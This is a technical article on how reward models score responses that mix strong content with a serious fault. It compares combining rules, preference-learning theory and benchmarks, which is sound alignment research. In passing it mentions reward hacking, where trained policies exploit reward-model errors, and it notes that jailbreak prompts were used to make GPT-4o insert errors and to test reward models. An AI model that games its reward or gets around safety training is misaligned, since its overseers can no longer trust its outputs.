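# How reward models score responses that are partly excellent and partly harmful

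## Reward models and the rules for combining good and bad parts

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, as a measure of how good the response is. Developers of large language models use it where human graders would be too slow. They train a model to write responses with high rewards, or have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one but cannot write a formula for the difference.

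A *mixed response* is good in most respects but has at least one serious fault. For example, a reply to a parent whose child has a fever might recommend fluids and rest, explain how to take a temperature, and list the warning signs that call for a doctor, but give a dose of medicine ten times too high. Another reply might explain clearly how antibiotics kill bacteria, then claim that they also cure flu. If strengths and faults are averaged, the sound advice in the fever reply can outweigh the dangerous dose, but if a serious fault acts as a *veto*, the reply fails whatever else it contains.

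### What the number is for

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in much early RLHF, adds another network that predicts the expected reward. PPO makes text more likely when its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely when it falls short, and limits how far one batch can move the policy.

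*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use the predicting network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original runs), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard version assigns this value to every token in the response. So if the fever reply scores above its group's mean, the update makes both the sound advice and the wrong dose more likely.

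In best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, the model writes N responses, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the top one. As in GRPO, a score matters only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. It therefore matters whether a mixed response scores above or below a plainer response without the fault.

### Where the number comes from

A *preference reward model* learns from pairs of responses in which a person or a model preferred one to the other. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the response into a single score. The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Each training example records which response was preferred but not which passage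 decided it, so any rule the model has for weighing a fault against strengths is implicit in its weights.

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, point out that such a model has to aggregate factuality, safety, reasoning quality and style implicitly, in a single pass. They suspect that this spreads its attention over many criteria and leaves none closely examined, a problem they call "judgment diffusion". Their direct evidence is fairly slight. They took one reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, counted how it divided its words among criteria on two subsets of a benchmark, and found the analysis spread thinly. The verdict could still weigh the criteria quite differently from the written analysis.

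An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. Lambert reprints a widely used judge prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The prompt includes no rule for combining them when a response is strong on five and disastrous on the sixth, so the judge has to supply one.

*Rubric rewards* can make the rule for combining good and bad parts explicit. A *rubric* is a checklist of written criteria, usually with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and a judge marks the response against them. In the "explicit" version, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results. In the "implicit" version, the judge sees the whole list and gives one overall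 rating from 1 to 10, so the judge model does the combining.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says rubrics are valuable mainly because they make implicit standards explicit, and warns that the reward can mislead when the rubric misses an important requirement. No rule for combining scores can correct that omission. If no criterion mentions doses, the tenfold overdose does not lower the score.

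### The combining rules

Suppose a response has n parts with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. A part may be a passage of text, a quality such as clarity, or a criterion in a rubric; the arithmetic is the same. The most common rule for rubrics is the *weighted sum*, which Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight so that rubrics of different lengths give comparable rewards:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

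One rubric scheme gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (errors to avoid) 0.9. Missing an essential item therefore lowers the score by as much as meeting one important and one optional item raises it. A rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints uses the same four categories and defines an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but in a weighted sum the omission only lowers the score somewhat.

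Even when faults have negative weights, good parts of a response can still offset bad ones. Suppose a rubric has five desirable criteria worth 1 point each and one fault worth −1, and the score is the total divided by the five available points. A response that meets four criteria and avoids the fault gets 0.8, the same score as a response that meets all five and commits the fault.

With equal weights, the weighted sum becomes the *mean*, S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, 2026) ranks responses by the mean of five scores for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. A rise of 0.1 in each of the other four scores therefore offsets a drop of 0.4 in accuracy.

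*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) stresses that weights and combining rules are separate choices; any set of weights can go with any rule. The paper adds that a judge may score good and bad responses far apart on one criterion and close together on another, so criteria with equal weights can affect the combined score unequally. One common remedy is to turn each score into a pass or a fail and count the passes. This is simple but produces many ties, and a dangerous failure lowers the count no more than a trivial one unless its criterion has a greater weight.

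The *minimum* scores the whole response by its worst part, S = min(s₁, …, sₙ). The *product* multiplies the part scores, S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, so a part scored 0 makes the whole score 0, and a part scored 0.1 cuts the product of the other parts to a tenth. Both are standard options for models that score pieces of a response. For outcome reward models, which estimate at each token whether the final answer will be correct, Lambert lists the mean, the minimum, the product, and a flag for whether any token falls below a threshold. For process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, the list includes the mean and the minimum.

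*Conjunctive scoring* gives credit for a group of requirements only when all of them hold. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) writes it for medical rubrics. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it does not. A group of m criteria with total weight W then earns

W × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

which is either W or nothing. The final reward is the sum over groups, divided by the total weight. This changes what a partial improvement is worth. If compliance with each criterion is independent of the others, making one criterion more likely to hold pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. In a group of four where each of the other three criteria holds half the time, that chance is one in eight. Where each holds nine times in ten, it is 73%. The paper also gives every group a "failure clause", a stated condition such as delaying urgent care that voids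 the group even if the response meets all its criteria. Between groups, however, the reward is still a sum, so a response can lose one group and make up for it in another.

A *veto*, which many papers call a gate, applies to the whole score. *CARE* (2026) has the most compact formula:

S = base × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

Here the base is an ordinary rubric reward, and each v is 1 if the response satisfies a particular constraint and 0 if not. *CARE* uses these constraints only for behaviour that games the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for models that answer questions about images, likewise gives partial credit for good points and cancels it when the judge confirms a pitfall.

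*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the veto to essential criteria. The content score drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The other criteria only adjust the scores of responses that pass both tests.

### Two answers under each rule

Answer A has seven parts that each score 0.9 and one dangerous part that scores 0.1. Answer B has eight mediocre parts that each score 0.7, and none of them is dangerous. The table uses a pass mark of 0.5 for the rules that need one.

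| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Weighted sum, dangerous part counted three times | 0.66 | 0.70 | B |
| Share of parts that pass | 0.875 | 1.00 | B |
| Two conjunctive groups of four | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Product | 0.048 | 0.058 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
| Veto on any failing part, mean otherwise | 0 | 0.70 | B |

Only the plain mean puts A first, but some of B's wins under the other rules are fragile. If A had five more sound parts, each scoring 0.9, its weighted sum would rise from 0.66 to 0.74, and it would rank first again with its dangerous part unchanged. With a heavier weight on the dangerous part, A would need more sound parts to offset it, but a long enough answer could still do so.

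The product has the opposite problem. It ranks B first by only about 0.01, because B's eight small shortfalls multiply into a large one. If B's parts scored 0.68 instead of 0.70, its product would fall to 0.046, below A's, although B would be no more dangerous. The product also shrinks as an answer gets longer. Each extra part scored 0.9 cuts it by 10%, so the five sound parts that raised A's score under the weighted sum would lower it here.

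The minimum and the veto do not change when A gets longer, but the minimum counts only the worst part, and the veto gives zero to two answers with the same dangerous dose even if one is otherwise far better. If every response in a GRPO group gets zero, the reward gives the policy no learning signal because no response scores above the mean. A veto with a threshold can also make the reward unstable. With a threshold of 0.5, if a judge's score for one part varies between 0.49 and 0.51, the reward for a strong answer jumps between zero and nearly full marks.

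Under the veto in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, scores depend heavily on which criteria are listed as essential. If the part where A goes wrong is the only essential one, A gets zero and B keeps its 0.70. If all eight parts are essential, B also gets zero, because more than one of its essential parts is merely acceptable.

Small margins also matter in training. In a GRPO group of just A and B, dividing by the standard deviation makes the two adjusted rewards equal and opposite, whether the raw gap was 0.10 or 0.01. Averaging puts A first, so the policy moves towards A, including its dose, while any rule that puts B first, even narrowly, moves the policy away from A by the same amount. Real groups are larger and the size of the gaps matters more there, but the order still has a large effect.

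### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Multi-criteria decision theory, the study of choices between options that differ on several conflicting criteria, has a name for this difference. In a *compensatory* rule, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. In a *non-compensatory* rule, a poor result on a critical criterion limits the outcome whatever the others show. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the distinction to scores for whole AI systems, and the formula works equally well for the parts of an answer. It is the power mean:

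S = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much good parts can make up for bad ones. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product), at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Answer B scores 0.70 at every value of p because all its parts are equal. Answer A scores 0.80, 0.68, 0.45 and 0.10 in those four cases, and it falls behind B when p drops just below 0.1.

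So compensation comes in degrees, and Fourati argues for the middle of the range on practical grounds. The minimum rises only when the weakest score improves, while the ordinary mean can hide very low scores. GPT-4 averages 27% across ten cognitive domains, but its geometric mean is 0% because it scored zero in some of them. A rule for rating answers can also be partly compensatory if it lets most parts trade off freely and exempts a few, as the vetoes above and grouping criteria do.

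The published formula for an explicit rubric reward largely shows which of these rules it follows. A preference reward model has no formula for combining parts, and often the only parts are those a reader marks out. To find out how it treats a fault, researchers have to add one to a response and measure the change in score, or examine the model's internals. Which rule reward models should follow is a separate question. Letting one fault veto the whole response seems right for a tenfold overdose but absurd for a misspelt drug name, so any scheme that uses a veto needs a reliable way to distinguish serious faults from minor ones.

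## Theory: what a score learned from comparisons does with strengths and faults

A preference reward model learns only from judgments of whole responses, so its training loss doesn't determine whether it averages the strengths and faults within a response. How a trained model weighs a fault depends on the comparisons in its training data, what its network can represent, and how developers combine its score with other scores.

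### The Bradley–Terry loss

Written out, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = sum over all pairs of log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

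Each term is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. As Lambert explains, this is maximum likelihood, meaning that training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning and no score marks the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

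In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each response has a fixed true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. They prove that, under these assumptions and with a reasonably smooth true reward, an ordinary neural network trained on enough comparisons will predict preferences accurately. The true reward need not be an average of a response's strengths and faults, so if annotators reject every answer with a dangerous dose, a network can in principle learn that rule.

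But the rate of learning that the proof guarantees is slower for rougher functions, and a veto is very rough, because one extra zero in a dose can separate the best score from the worst. The network will need many more examples to learn the difference unless its internal representation already puts the answers with and without the extra zero far apart. Examples are also scarce. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models. Each of those models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, while a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in just one. The score for a new mixed response is therefore extrapolated from other responses, few of which may contain a similar fault.

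### How averaging gets in

Suppose annotators compare a thorough answer that contains a tenfold overdose with a safe but less thorough one. If 99% choose the safe answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores 4.6 points higher (the natural log of 99). The best gap falls to 2.2 points if 90% choose it and 0.85 if 70% do. Even if everyone who notices the overdose rejects that answer, annotators who miss it shrink the gap. The gap reflects how often the fault decided the comparison, which is only loosely related to how much harm the fault would do.

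Strengths can then offset this finite penalty. If an overdose lowers the score by 2.2 points and each useful detail raises it by 0.5, five useful details outweigh the overdose. The loss does not require scores to add up this way, but some reward models work like this because they fit a linear formula to a fixed set of features. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result showing that such models can score response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A.

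In a toy case, a reward model has a single feature, the number of useful details. An excellent answer has 12, a plain safe answer has 2, and a mixed answer has 3 plus an overdose. All annotators rank the excellent answer first, the plain one second and the mixed one last. The excellent answer has 10 more details than the plain one and 9 more than the mixed one, while the plain answer beats the mixed one with one fewer. The best fit is about +0.36 points per detail, so the mixed answer scores higher than the plain one. Real reward models usually train their features along with the final layer, and Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case, though they cite an extension to richer models. These results prove that such failures are possible but do not show how common they are.

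Finite gaps also carry over into the trained policy. Most RLHF maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence between the two distributions of responses. The ideal solution has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/γ)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of response y and γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, a gap of 2.2 points makes the overdose answer nine times less likely relative to the safe one. With γ = 0.5 the factor is 81. No finite gap brings the probability to zero.

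### Strict vetoes and large penalties

A strict veto ranks every response without a serious fault above every response with one, and compares strengths only when both responses have a serious fault or neither does. Economists call this a *lexicographic preference*, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

If safety and helpfulness both vary continuously, and any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in helpfulness, no single score can represent the preference. Suppose such a score existed. At each level of safety, the scores of the least and most helpful answers would mark out an interval, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a rational number that no other interval contains. But there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational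 numbers, so the score cannot exist.

A finite penalty can stop strengths from offsetting a serious fault, as a veto would, if the fault is either present or absent and helpfulness is bounded. The penalty must exceed the most that strengths can add. For example, if helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and a serious fault subtracts 11 points, the best faulty answer scores −1 and the worst clean answer scores 0. Raw Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so strengths can in principle outweigh any penalty fixed in advance.

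When requirements are ranked, each rank needs a weight large enough that all the lower ranks combined cannot outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies this idea to five goals for an AI agent, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch reachable, reporting truthfully, limiting side effects and doing its task. Fixed gaps between the weights enforce this order, provided the agent has reliable estimates for all five goals.

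Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, calculate how large a penalty must be when it applies to a policy's average behaviour. Their training objective is

expected reward − λ × max(0, expected harm − d)

where d is the permitted level of harm. If rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit can gain at most R, while exceeding it by ε costs λε. A penalty weight λ of at least R/ε therefore keeps the excess to ε or less. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.01, that means a weight of 1,000. In practice they use a fixed, moderate weight and find that it keeps safety high. The guarantee covers average harm only, because they expect a limit on every single response to make optimisation brittle.

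A veto also needs a line between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone do not provide. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains its harm model on both comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues point out that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, since five responses yield ten pairs but only five labels. Even if all five are safe, each pair still pushes one of them towards "unsafe". In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the reply is to call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF model gives this harmless reply a harm score of 0.80, while Pandit and colleagues' classifier, trained on labels alone, gives it 0.05.

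### The log-sigmoid transformation

Developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and add the scores, which again means a high score on one can offset a low score on the other, even if each model is accurate. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start from what the policy should produce and derive a different way to combine the scores.

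Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. The aim is a policy that samples from the original model's responses on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, and with an exponent to control how strongly training pursues that aim, the target is

π_target(y) ∝ π₀(y) × P(G = 1 | y)^(1/γ)

KL-penalised training on a reward u produces π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/γ), up to a constant. The two match when

u(y) = log P(G = 1 | y)

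The next step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The Bradley–Terry model then gives P(G = 1 | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), and so

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores and provides the fixed line that raw scores lack.

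With several properties, the response should be good on all of them. Separate reward models give the probability of success on each property but not the probability of success on all at once, so the derivation needs an extra assumption. For a given prompt and response, whether an annotator judges it good on one property must be independent of the judgements on the others. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

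u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁_ref) + … + log σ(rₙ(y) − rₙ_ref)

Well below the reference, each term falls almost point for point with the raw score. Above it, the term levels off just under zero, which limits how much great helpfulness can raise the combined score. At γ = 1, improving a response from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes it ten times as likely under a policy trained on raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under one trained on transformed scores.

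Wang and colleagues compare a balanced response, which has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, with a lopsided one at 0.45 and 0.99. Raw Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

- Balanced: 2.197 + 2.197 = 4.394
- Lopsided: −0.201 + 4.595 = 4.394

The raw sums are equal, but the transformed scores are log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 for the balanced response and log(0.45 × 0.99) = log 0.4455 for the other. Training therefore favours the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1.

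In this example, the balanced response ranks higher even if the two judgements are not independent, because its probability of being good on both counts is at least 0.80, while the lopsided response's is at most 0.45. In closer cases, the ranking does depend on independence. If the judgements are independent, a response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.36 and loses to one with 0.40 and 0.99, which scores 0.396. But if the same annotators who find the first response helpful also find it harmless, its true probability of being good on both counts is 0.6. The two judgements are likely to be linked in this way when one fault, such as a wrong dose, makes an answer both harmful and unhelpful.

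The transformed sum can also let a high helpfulness score outweigh a low harmlessness score. It is the logarithm of a product, so it has the same weakness as rewards that multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score. A response that scores 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness has a product of 0.099, slightly higher than the 0.095 for a safe but useless reply that scores 0.10 and 0.95.

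The models in the experiments were small even for 2024. Each reward model had 220 million parameters and was trained on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness or harmlessness, and the policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and its two scores were more balanced. Its lead was largest after heavy training, when policies trained on the raw sum exploited errors in the reward models (reward hacking). The definition of a win suited the method, since both require success on each property. The transformation also cannot restore a missing penalty if the harmlessness model barely lowers its score for a buried overdose.

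### Borda count: when the criterion is missing from the data

Many preference datasets mix comparisons that annotators made for different reasons, but don't record those reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these unrecorded influences *hidden context*. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a network that can give each response any score.

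Halpern and colleagues prove that, where the loss is lowest, sorting responses by score gives the same order as sorting them by actual average win rate. At that point, each response's average win rate as predicted by the scores equals its actual average win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the response's score.

Suppose a question about a risky home remedy gets three replies. The first is detailed but gives a dangerous dose, the second is careful but incomplete, and the third is a refusal. Annotators who judge helpfulness rank them in that order, from best to worst. Those who judge harmlessness put the dangerous reply last and choose between the other two at random. The table shows each reply's average win rate against the other two.

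| Reply | 55% of comparisons judge helpfulness | 70% judge helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, dangerous dose | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Careful, partial | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The dangerous reply ranks first once helpfulness decides more than 60% of comparisons, no matter how dangerous the dose is. If the reply were mildly rude instead of dangerous, the table would be the same as long as harmlessness annotators still ranked it last.

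A response's win rate also depends on which other responses are in the comparison pool. In the 55% case, adding three reworded copies of the dangerous reply lowers the careful reply's win rate to 0.515 and leaves the original dangerous reply at 0.520, so the order flips although no annotator has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others in the pool, but someone must first decide which responses count as similar.

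More comparisons of the same kind cannot reveal how severe a fault is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine one option worth 0 and another worth +3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. Comparisons between them split evenly, and would still do so if the second option were worth +1 and −3, even though its average value would be −1 instead of +1. Preference learning reproduces the order of average values when the hidden influences affect all options alike, but a dangerous dose affects only the answers that contain it.

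*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds how much average value can be lost when people value responses differently. As the KL penalty weakens, training moves all probability to the Borda winner. The best response's average value is at most ((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))² times the winner's, where β measures how strongly annotators' choices follow their values. This limit is about 1.2 at β = 1 and about 6.4 at β = 5.

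A single annotator can also switch criteria from pair to pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that preferences can then run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. For example, an annotator might pick the more detailed answer unless the other is obviously safer. Suppose answer A is slightly more detailed and slightly riskier than B, and B is slightly more detailed and slightly riskier than C. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A because C is obviously safer. The annotator vetoes the riskier answer only when the difference in risk is large enough to notice, and a reward model has to fit these circular preferences into a single ranking.

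Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context by training Llama-2-7B reward models on Anthropic's data, in which answers were compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, the criterion was usually clear from the prompt, and a model trained on both kinds of comparison learned to apply the right one. To strengthen the effect of hidden context, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

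They also trained reward models that return a distribution of scores for each response. Responses on which the two criteria clash get a wide distribution. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution instead of its mean cut the failure rate of one version from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

### Which safety rules keep their weight

Some reward models score a response on several safety rules and then add up the results. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ENCORE, a method for setting each rule's weight in the sum. Entropy measures how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible values. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. ENCORE gives rule k a weight proportional to e^(−Hₖ/2), where Hₖ is the rule's entropy,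 so rules with more evenly spread ratings count for less.

A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people had preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 on the datasets tested. Li and colleagues also prove that if the weights start near zero and are learned by Bradley–Terry training, the weight of a rule with maximal entropy stays near zero.

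The argument follows from the gradient. At each training step, the push on rule k's weight is proportional to the sum over pairs of

(1 − P) × (rating of preferred response − rating of rejected response)

where P is the probability that the model currently assigns to the annotator's actual choice. If the rule's ratings have nothing to do with the choices, positive and negative terms cancel and the weight barely moves. That much is right, but it concerns uninformative rules, and the proof simply equates high entropy with random guessing. A rule could use every rating from 0 to 1 equally often and still always rate the preferred response higher. Its entropy would be maximal, its accuracy perfect, and its weight would grow. The conference version, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, extends the claim to partly noisy rules and calls entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness", which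 again depends on the observed correlation and not on the proof.

The opposite case matters more for mixed responses. Suppose a rule about dangerous doses gives 1 to 99% of responses and 0 to the rest. Its entropy is very low, about 0.06, so ENCORE gives it a high weight. Gradient training raises its weight much more slowly at first. The rule separates the two responses in only about 2% of pairs, so even if the preferred response is always the one that scores 1, the average initial push on the rule's weight is 0.01. A style rule that rates the preferred response 0.2 higher in every pair gets a push of 0.1. The dose rule's weight can catch up with long training, because every pair it separates pushes the weight in the same direction, but early on the weights mostly reflect how often each rule separates the responses.

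ENCORE's scores remain compensatory in any case. With ten rules and eleven possible ratings, its formula can give a rule a weight of at most about 0.27, so failing one rule completely lowers the score by no more than about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights. Those items mostly test whether a model should refuse or answer, so the result is little evidence of how ENCORE scores a good answer with one bad passage. A check with a second base model is hard to interpret, because its five task scores are identical to those of another experiment in the 2025 paper, but the overall average differs.

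### Averaging over responses

Even when a reward model scores every response correctly, standard training introduces a second average, because it maximises the expected reward over all the responses a policy might give. Suppose one policy always earns 7, and another earns 8 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other. The second has the higher mean, 7.42, so training favours it. The bad response would have to score below −92 for the first policy to have the higher mean. Best-of-N sampling has less of this problem because it chooses among individual responses, so a correctly scored harmful response loses to any better candidate.

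Training may also miss rare failures. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, a GRPO group of 64 has a 6% chance of containing one.

One alternative is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. Over the worst 5%, the risky policy averages −3.6 and the steady one 7, so the steady one scores higher. But CVaR still averages the rewards within that fraction. If the disaster happened once in 10,000 responses, the risky policy would average 7.88 over its worst 5% and again score higher than the steady one.

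Limits on expected harm have the same weakness. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an expectation, being a single statistic, can miss rare catastrophes. They compare whole distributions of harm using *first-order stochastic dominance*. In its plain form, this requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of harm. How much safety this provides depends on the reference policy, because the requirement still permits rare failures that the reference policy already has.

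*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends the lexicographic veto to probabilities. If one outcome is infinitely bad, a policy's value consists of two numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected utility when it is avoided. Policies are ranked by the first number, and the second only breaks ties. No finite penalty can reproduce this ranking, because under a finite penalty any gain in quality would justify a small enough increase in risk. But taken literally, the rule would rank a policy that refuses every request at zero risk above one that gives a million good answers and one disastrous one.

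## Controlled edits: how preference reward models react to one added fault

Researchers can infer how a preference reward model combines good and bad parts from how its scores change, even though the model has no written rule for doing so. They change one thing in a response, score both versions against the same prompt, and subtract. If the fever reply scores 6.0 with the right dose and 3.8 with a dose ten times too high, the overdose lowers the score by 2.2 points.

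Researchers cannot distinguish averaging from a veto by measuring a single drop in score. A fall of 2.2 points might put the reply below every safe alternative, or another paragraph of good advice might make up for it. To find out, researchers also have to vary the quality of the rest of the response. The table shows how far one serious fault would lower the score of answers with 4, 8 or 16 parts. Under the mean, the faulty part's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Under the sum and the veto, each part of the clean answer is worth 0.5 points. The fault subtracts 3 points under the sum and cuts the total to zero under the veto.

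| Rule | Drop with 4 parts | 8 parts | 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum with a fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Veto | 2 | 4 | 8 |

As the good material in an answer grows, the score drop from an added fault shrinks under the mean, stays the same under the sum and grows under the veto. A faulty answer that is otherwise good enough outscores a mediocre answer with no fault under the mean or the sum, but never under the veto.

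Most benchmarks don't measure how far the score drops. They report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. If the two responses are otherwise alike, accuracy shows whether the fault lowers the score but not how much weight the fault has. To test that weight, a benchmark has to make the faulty response better in some other way.

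### A factual error against better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used style as that advantage. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and a faulty response. For each general-knowledge prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then was given a jailbreak prompt to make it add factual errors to that answer. Human annotators checked both versions.

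GPT-4o also rewrote every response in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Each prompt therefore gives nine pairings of a correct response with a faulty one. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the correct response is longer or better formatted, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the faulty response is. Guessing would score 50% on all three.

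Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows three of the top 20.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the best average score, but it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where the faulty response had the better style. So did 12 other models in the top 20, whose scores on hard pairs ranged from 33.1% to 69.4% across all 20. SOLAR had the highest of these scores and did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests a bias towards plainer answers more than an ability to ignore style.

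A model may get a low hard score because it misses the fault and scores the responses on style, or because it detects the fault but gives style more weight. Only the second is compensation. Skywork's scores allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly whenever it detects the fault, whatever the styles, and otherwise picks at random between responses in the same style. A normal score of 74.7% then means that it detects the fault in about 49% of pairs. To reach 89.0% on easy pairs, it must choose the better-styled response in about 78% of the rest. Its hard score should then be about 60%, but it was 46.6%. Missed faults therefore probably explain much of the failure, but style also seems to have outweighed some faults that the model detected.

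One example in RM-Bench is close to an ideal controlled edit. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the false sentence's score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop from the error.

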